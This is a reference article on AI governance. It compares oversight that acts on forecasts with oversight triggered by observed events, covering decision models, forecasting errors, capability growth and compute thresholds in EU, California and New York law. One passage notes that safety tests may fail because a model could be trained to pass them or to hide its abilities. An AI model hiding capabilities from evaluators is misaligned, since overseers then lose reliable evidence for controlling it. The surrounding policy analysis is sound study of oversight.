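# AI Oversight That Reacts to Observations Instead of Predictions

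## Acting on forecasts and acting on observations

In trigger-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a certain event occurs, and acts when it sees that event. The event might be a training run above a set size, a failed safety test or a serious accident. In much AI policy, officials and experts instead try to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and what harm could follow, and they choose rules to suit the forecast.

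Both approaches try to deal with the fact that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Other fields have faced similar problems for decades. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep price falls, unemployment insurance pays out more in a recession without a new law, and central banks and bank supervisors use formulas as guides to interest rates and capital requirements. There are few cases from AI so far, so much of the evidence on how such rules work comes from these other fields.

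### Predict, then act

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, call the forecasting approach "predict-then-act". *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts assemble the available evidence into a best estimate of the future and then recommend the action that suits that estimate. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) breaks the method into three questions that analysts ask in order: what will future conditions be, what is the best near-term decision, and how sensitive is that decision to the conditions? Analysts therefore consider doubts about the forecast only after they have a favorite plan.

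Acting on forecasts works well when the forecasts are accurate and undisputed, as with a harbor master's tide table. Lempert and colleagues see two problems with it under what they call deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. The first is gridlock, because people who disagree about the forecast argue over it and never get to the policy. The second is overconfidence, because a policy that fits one forecast closely can fail when the future turns out differently. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that prediction-based advice can undermine trust in the experts who give it.

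AI fits the definition of deep uncertainty fairly well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of systems that could do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found that even colleagues with the same background, employer and data often disagree widely about how soon such systems will come and how dangerous they will be. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Waiting for researchers to agree on a date would delay legislation for a long time. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, directly criticizes AI governance for gridlock and overconfidence, and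 *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public oversight cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030.

RAND's alternative, robust decision making, works backward from a proposed plan. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they change the plan so that it holds up under more of those assumptions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes) sets out an early full version of the idea. The result is often a modest set of first steps, a list of indicators to watch, and further actions that the parties agree in advance to take if an indicator moves. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, a mechanism that keeps emission cuts going but stops their cost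 from rising too far.

The best-documented example in this literature is a long-range water plan that the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale supplier in Southern California, adopted in 2005. The plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND tested it in 200 simulated futures running to 2030. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning that supply and shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were high only in futures where rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of the rain seeped into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

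RAND then kept the plan's first steps and added a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a preset threshold. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency settled on this version plus some extra early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which brought the count to 25. These results come from a model, and RAND was testing its own method, so we cannot use them to measure what monitoring saved in California. However, they show how much of a plan's weakness can come from its inability to change.

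London's flood plan is a real-world example. Officials check indicators such as population, housing, habitat and the condition of flood defenses every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved the deadline for choosing how to replace the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect the city from storm surges, from 2050 to 2040. It also moved the deadline for adapting defenses upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

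### Who decides

Both water plans respond to observations. California's plan called for corrective action when a preset threshold was reached, whereas in London the indicators inform a review and officials then decide what to do.

Whether a policy responds to forecasts or to observations is a separate question from whether a rule or a person decides, and all four combinations exist. People often confuse the two questions, assuming that a policy that reacts to events must act automatically, or that one based on forecasts always relies on expert judgment.

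| | A person decides | A rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A regulator blocks the release of an AI model because its experts judge that the model will prove dangerous | A central bank sets interest rates by a formula that uses its own inflation forecast |
| Observation | A government stops an AI model after a report about it arrives | A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a fixed percentage |

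In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models from the AI company Anthropic in response to outside research, as Ma (2026) reported. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Officials used discretion, the power to decide case by case whether and how to act.

Rules can be flexible, though. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same conduct in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A trigger is the second kind. It changes policy in response to events, but doesn't let policymakers choose how policy changes.

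Waiting for observations protects against bad forecasts. Binding officials to a rule takes away their choice, but it protects against a different problem, which can arise even when everyone's forecasts are right.

### Promises that do not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of that fault, using the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, nobody would move in. But people know that once the houses stand, protecting them becomes the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise was best to make but its maker gains by breaking it later.

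Earlier arguments for rules, such as Milton Friedman's in 1948, held that officials should follow rules because they do not know how strongly or how soon their measures will work. In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, officials share the public's goals and know exactly what their actions will do, yet they still achieve less with discretion than with a binding rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains why, using two periods. In the first, people make decisions that depend on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, the government can no longer influence those decisions, so it does not consider them when it chooses its policy. A government that could bind itself in the first period would have taken them into account.

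Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. They assume that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, xᵉ expected inflation, x actual inflation and λ a positive constant. If λ were 0.5, inflation two points above expectations would lower unemployment by one point. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. A little surprise inflation would then create some extra jobs, so the government is tempted to break its promise. People see this and come to expect inflation, and their expectations keep rising until still more inflation would do more harm than good in the government's view. At that point actual and expected inflation are equal, so unemployment is back at u*. A government with no choice but to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment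 without the inflation.

None of this requires officials to be "stupid or evil", as the two economists put it. They recommend rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when an official departs from one, and slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years. The Royal Swedish Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this work.

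Forecasts that overlook this problem can be badly wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States agreed to cover insurers' very large losses from terrorism. In 2007 Congress debated whether to renew the scheme, which it went on to do. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the scheme would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack, an assumption much like the flood-plain promise. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others. At almost any other level of compensation, the agencies would have found that the scheme would save taxpayers money, because taxpayers would have paid for the uninsured anyway.

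The argument also applies to AI wherever developers plan around what they expect a government to do. Suppose a government announces that it will withdraw any model that fails a safety test after release. Withdrawing a model hurts the hospitals and businesses that have built their work around it, which makes the government reluctant to act. A developer who foresees this reluctance has less reason to test carefully before release. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their if-then plans. A company might post a bond that it would lose if one of its declared triggers fired and it did nothing, which would give it a financial reason to keep its promise.

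This argument for binding officials depends on people who look ahead and adjust, so it doesn't apply when officials face a purely natural hazard. The exception for emergencies also restores some discretion, because somebody has to declare the emergency.

### The parts of an automatic rule

An automatic rule has four parts: a signal, a trigger, a response and a release condition. In a household fuse, the signal is the current through the wire, and the trigger is a current well above the fuse's rating. In response, a strip of metal melts and cuts the power, without anyone having to decide. The release condition is that somebody fits a new fuse.

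A thermostat differs mainly in how its response ends. It might automatically switch the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off again at 20°C. An AI rule could follow either pattern. If a serious incident report obliged a developer to suspend a model, the rule might let the model return once an independent tester had confirmed a repair, or it might leave that decision to an official, in which case only the suspension would be automatic.

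Fuses can also fail. If a fuse is too small, running a heater and a kettle together will blow it even though the wiring is in no danger, which is a false alarm. If a candle sets fire to the curtains, the fuse does nothing because the current doesn't change, which is a miss. The response lag is the time between a danger arising and the response taking effect. It can be a fraction of a second for a fuse, but a government has to notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision. An automatic rule shortens only the deciding, so if nobody detects the problem for six months, the response will still come at least six months late.

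### The forecast inside the trigger

The contrast between acting on forecasts and acting on observations is one of degree, because rules that react to observations also depend on predictions. An electrician who picks a fuse predicts that the cable behind it can safely carry the rated current but not a great deal more. Anyone who sets a trigger for AI similarly predicts that danger begins near the chosen level. The California agency's signal was itself partly a forecast, since it measured a gap between projected supply and demand. Kydland and Prescott want economists to use theory to predict how competing rules would perform before anyone adopts one.

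The contrast is still useful because a trigger needs a narrower prediction. Predict-then-act requires a forecast of what will happen and, usually, when, while a trigger requires only the conditional claim that if the signal reaches a certain level, the danger is close enough to justify a certain response. An expert who expects a dangerous capability in 2027 and one who expects it in 2040 can support the same rule, provided they agree on how to recognize the capability and what to do about it.

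Sarma and colleagues doubt that people can agree on that much. They recommend concrete triggers for *reassessing* policy, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones.

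That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because no responses were tied to the milestones, so we can't tell whether automatic ones would have worked. It does show how easy it is to set a trigger at the wrong point. A rule that halted AI development when a model passed the bar exam would have produced a false alarm. Mengesha warns that false alarms make a rule less credible and create pressure to relax it, while misses let harm build up unseen.

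Forecasting is still useful under a system of triggers, as Sarma and colleagues also argue, because it helps officials decide which indicators to watch and when to revisit a policy. It matters most when the response is slow. If a safeguard takes a year to put in place, the trigger has to fire about a year before the danger arrives, so officials setting the trigger have to forecast how fast AI will advance during that year.

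## When a late reaction beats an uncertain forecast

A government that waits to observe a danger always responds late, by the length of its response lag. One that acts on a forecast may respond on time, or it may act months or years too early or too late. To choose between the two approaches, a government has to compare its response lag with the forecaster's usual error and decide how much worse it is to be late than early.

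### A model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration made for this reference, and its numbers don't come from data. Suppose a danger will arise on some date, and a safeguard would ideally take effect on that date. Each month the safeguard is late adds a loss of *a*, the harm it would have prevented. Each month it is early adds a loss of *b*, which combines the expense of the safeguard and the lost benefits of the technology. A government that reacts is always late by the response lag *L*, so its loss is *aL*.

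The forecaster's estimates of the date are right on average, but each one misses by a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and s is 12 months, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a year of the true date. The forecaster can also add a safety margin, like a traveler who leaves early for the airport.

Moving the action a day earlier saves a day's worth of a if it would have been late, and costs a day's worth of b if it would have been early. The forecaster should therefore keep moving it earlier until the chance of being late, multiplied by a, equals the chance of being early, multiplied by b. At that point the action comes early in a share a/(a + b) of cases. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve below which that share of the distribution lies. The best margin is then z × s, and the forecaster's expected cost is

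(a + b) × s × φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Reacting is cheaper if aL is less than this, which means

L < (1 + b/a) × s × φ(z)

If being a month late is as harmful as being a month early, z is 0 and φ(z) is about 0.40, so reacting is better than forecasting when the lag is below about 0.8s. If being a month late is nine times as harmful, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is about 0.18, so reacting is better only when the lag is below about 0.2s. The table gives the results for a forecast error of 12 months.

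| Cost of a month late | Best time to act on the forecast | Reacting is cheaper if the lag is below |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of a month early | 15 months after the forecast date | 21 months |
| Same as a month early | On the forecast date | 9.6 months |
| 9 times a month early | 15 months before the forecast date | 2.3 months |
| 99 times a month early | 28 months before the forecast date | 10 days |

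The more harm a late reaction does, the stronger the case for forecasting, because a government that acts on a forecast can act earlier than one that waits for the danger. However, it then has to impose a safeguard more than a year before anyone expects to need it. People who doubt the forecast will object, and if they delay the safeguard, much of the advantage of acting early is lost.

The model leaves out false alarms and misses, which would make reacting less attractive. It also leaves out bias in the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster's dates are on average a year too late, and the forecaster doesn't know it. With s still at 12 months, the limit on the lag rises from 9.6 to about 14 months when being late is as bad as being early, and from 2.3 to about 4 months when being late is nine times as bad.

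### How far off AI forecasts have been

Most AI forecasters have been biased in this way, expecting progress later than it came. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

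These are some of the predictions that Todd checked:

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters on an expert panel | Reached in April 2026 |
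| OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

The forecast errors range from about half a year for revenue to 28 years for mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030, and they were more than three years ahead of that forecast. If the standard deviation were three years instead of one, the limits on the lag would triple, to about 29 months if reacting late is as harmful as reacting early and 7 months if it is nine times as harmful.

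Earlier contests had similar results. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional superforecasters to predict scores on two difficult tests, and they guessed far too low, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Forecasters were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did even worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI progress, though, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists 24.6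 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. Both groups thought the actual outcomes unlikely, so calling in better forecasters would not have fixed the problem.

Researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task also moved earlier, from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of predicting that such machines are 15 to 25 years away.

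AI may not always beat the forecasts. Most of the predictions that Todd scored are about test results and revenue, and forecasters did better on effects in the wider economy. They expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Overall, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Todd's own early forecasts were too low, largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd corrected for this by the end of 2025 and did better afterward.

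However, corrections can overshoot. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, predicted that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. By March, Cotra (2026) had raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours in November. That is close to Cotra's first guess, although METR had changed to newer and harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

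### What a lag costs when AI improves quickly

In the model so far, every month of delay does the same harm. If the danger is growing, later months do more harm. A danger that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task that AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. A danger that grew at that pace would become about 1.6 times as large in 10 weeks, 10 times as large in a year and 100 times as large in two years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make a danger about 3.3 times as large in a year. A government that needs a year to respond now faces about three times as much growth as it would have at the older pace, even if its procedures are no slower.

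The 3.6-month figure agrees with *METR time horizons now 10x year* (early 2026), which estimated growth at about 10 times a year, up from about three times before 2024. That post also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of more than two. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month figure would mean growth of between about 8 and 13 times a year.

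Growth also makes a late forecast more harmful. Suppose that in the model the monthly loss from acting late starts at a and doubles every 3.6 months. If acting late and acting early start out equally harmful, the forecaster now acts 14 months before the forecast date instead of on it, and the limit on the lag falls from 9.6 to about 7.9 months. If acting late starts out nine times as harmful as acting early, the limit hardly moves from 2.3 months. Fast growth is therefore a reason to shorten the lag, but it doesn't by itself show that a government should rely on forecasts.

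Task length does not measure harm, and nobody knows whether harm from AI doubles every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but AI agents do worse on messier work. Ability may not grow in step with task length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

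The gap between tests and real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam converted scores from a different capability index into task lengths. But OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which suggests that doubling times based on tests may overstate how fast AI's practical effects are growing.

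The formula can also understate the danger, because some abilities appear suddenly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this with water freezing at a certain temperature. Their example is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath when earlier models had managed 2 percent. If a dangerous ability arrived in a similar jump, there might be nothing to measure until the model that had it was finished.

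### Harms that cannot be undone

Waiting to observe a harm doesn't help if the harm is permanent. A government can withdraw a faulty medical chatbot and compensate its users, but it can't recall an engineered virus or bring back the people it has killed. Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time people understand what AI systems can do and what effects they have, "it may be too late to intervene effectively."

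Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and achieve much less once it has spread everywhere. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken even as the evidence of danger gets stronger. Kolt and colleagues expect a similar pattern where AI systems spread quickly and connect to one another, because one failure can set off others. For example, regulators might have to deal with a flaw in a popular automated trading tool before it has done most of its damage.

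In the model, permanent harm makes a very large compared with b. When a is 99 times b, a reaction has to arrive within 10 days to beat a forecast with an error of 12 months. As the ratio rises further, the time limit for reacting approaches zero.

However, this is an argument against waiting for the harm, and a trigger can respond to something earlier. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes triggers based on capabilities, patterns of incidents and signs of misuse, which would automatically start stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. Under such a rule, a government could restrict a model that had helped testers plan how to build a virus, before anyone used the model to build one.

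A warning sign that comes before the danger acts as a new forecast with a smaller error. Suppose responding a month late is nine times as bad as responding a month early, and the response takes 10 weeks. Reacting to the danger itself then has about the same expected loss as acting on a forecast with a 12-month error. If the time between a warning sign and the danger has a standard deviation of only three months, responding to the sign cuts that loss by about three-quarters. For this to work, the sign must come about six months before the danger on average, which leaves just over two months for the response and the rest as a safety margin.

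The sign therefore has to be both early and reliable. *A Moving Target*, an essay on the timing of AI regulation, argues that the available signs are usually one or the other. Its example of an early sign is how companies allocate their computing power. But the same chips can serve many purposes, and nobody could have used public data on them to foresee the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Effects on jobs and growth are more reliable, but they may show up only after a sudden jump in ability. AI systems could also spend months just short of an important ability and then gain it through a minor improvement.

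Test results and near misses fall between these extremes and are the best candidates for triggers against permanent harm. According to the essay, tests may be unreliable too, because developers could train a model to pass them or have it hide its abilities. If a possible harm is permanent and nobody can name a dependable warning sign, a government has to act on a forecast or accept the risk.

### The case for waiting to regulate

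The first row of the model's table describes the opposite situation, where acting a month early does nine times as much harm as acting a month late. Reacting is then better than acting on a forecast, even with a lag of 21 months. Acting early could be that much worse if a premature law set the wrong requirements and was hard to change, while the harm in the meantime was modest and reversible.

*A Moving Target* makes this case with the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed mainly at deployed systems, such as software with a particular use. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, the drafters added late provisions for them, including compute thresholds and duties that apply before release. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which made thresholds based on training compute a poorer guide. The essay compares such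 laws to Singapore's defenses in the Second World War, when the British had installed heavy guns against a sea attack from the south but the Japanese army came from the north on bicycles.

Waiting can also improve the forecast. If a year of observation cut the standard deviation from 12 months to six, it would halve the forecaster's expected loss. This helps only if the danger doesn't arrive during that year, and Kolt and colleagues' pandemic comparison illustrates how a better-informed government may have fewer useful options left.

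The essay supports acting during the wait through whistleblower protection, reporting requirements and outside testing, which are useful whatever form AI takes and help a government see what is happening. In the model's terms, these measures shorten the lag by speeding up detection, which makes waiting much safer, and adopting them early does little harm. The essay also opposes a proposed federal ban on state AI laws because the need to act could arise at any time.

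A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. That would shorten the lag by more, since nobody would have to negotiate a bill after the warning came. *A Moving Target* objects that politicians get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. Another problem is that most existing rules state no such condition. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Act lets officials change its list of high-risk uses but doesn't specify what evidence should lead them to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. But the lag then includes the time officials take to agree that the evidence is sufficient.

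A condition written into law may not stay useful. The compute thresholds in the AI Act and in SB 1047, a failed California bill, were already triggers. According to *A Moving Target*, SB 1047's thresholds would within about a year have become a poor way to identify the most advanced models.

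## Compute thresholds

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to pick out the AI models that need closer oversight. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute that triggers closer oversight.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips and electricity. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the recitals of the EU's AI Act assume companies should know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. A safety test can't give notice this early, because it needs a model to test.

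Compute is also hard to hide. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers each see part of the activity.

More compute has generally produced more capable models. Kolt and colleagues describe how training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, falls along a regular curve as compute grows. But researchers can't tell from the curve which abilities will appear. GPT-3 had much the same structure as earlier models, but at its larger size it could pick up a new task from a few examples.

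For a dense language model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

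A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of about this size. The developer of the example model would cross the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training, but would need about 42 trillion to cross California's.

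### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models, whose failures could harm a whole society. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to evaluate the model before the duties apply.

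Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

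Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties that follow. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders and report serious incidents.

Developers do not have to halt a model because it crossed the compute threshold. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Officials decide whether to use these powers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission plans to talk with companies first and use its formal powers when talks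 fall short.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to a company as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, which can be months before the total reaches the threshold.

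Every such company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that lawmakers set no particular standards for these documents. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Violations can lead to civil penalties, but the law gives no official the power to halt a training run.

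New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 10²⁶ definition and revenue test as California's law. It also comes closer to an automatic stop by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so filing one is no harder for a company whose model is dangerous. The state must also give notice and hold a hearing before it penalizes a company that hasn't filed.

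The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because a president can revoke an executive order alone, a threshold set by one does little to bind a government that no longer wants it.

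| Rule | Line | What is automatic | What takes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test and secure the model | Accepting a rebuttal, designating a smaller model, imposing a fine, restricting a model |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report, plus a risk plan if revenue exceeds $500 million | Seeking a civil penalty |
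| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, plus a bar on large developers with no statement on file | Seeking or imposing a penalty |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Any further action |

### How many models cross the lines

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold.

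These are estimates because many developers don't publish the numbers that the formula needs. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10²⁵ but couldn't rule out that they were above it. Compute may be hard to hide entirely, but an outsider often can't tell whether a model is above a threshold, so regulators depend on developers to report compute honestly.

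The number of models above compute thresholds is likely to rise quickly, and a regulator that can closely examine a handful of models can't do the same for hundreds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from 10 to 80, depending mostly on investment and on how many companies could afford large training runs. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

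Neither threshold has changed so far. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that as of April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but the official text of July 27, 2026 still has 10²⁵.

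The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out a yearly review of the definition. The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the threshold. Lawmakers removed a provision from the bill that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the law's scope.

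### Where compute and capability come apart

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Epoch AI's main projection has the largest training runs growing 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold equal to the largest run today would be a tenth of the largest run about 18 months later. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months and warns that a fixed threshold will miss models that are just as powerful but need less compute to train. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Both trends are gradual enough that a yearly review could keep up, but newer training methods have made the link between compute and capability less regular.

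In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. All three laws count the computing operations used in this process. However, each of these operations may add more ability than one used to train on text, and lawmakers set their thresholds when developers used nearly all their compute on text. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores because the earlier relationship between compute and scores may not hold for reasoning models.

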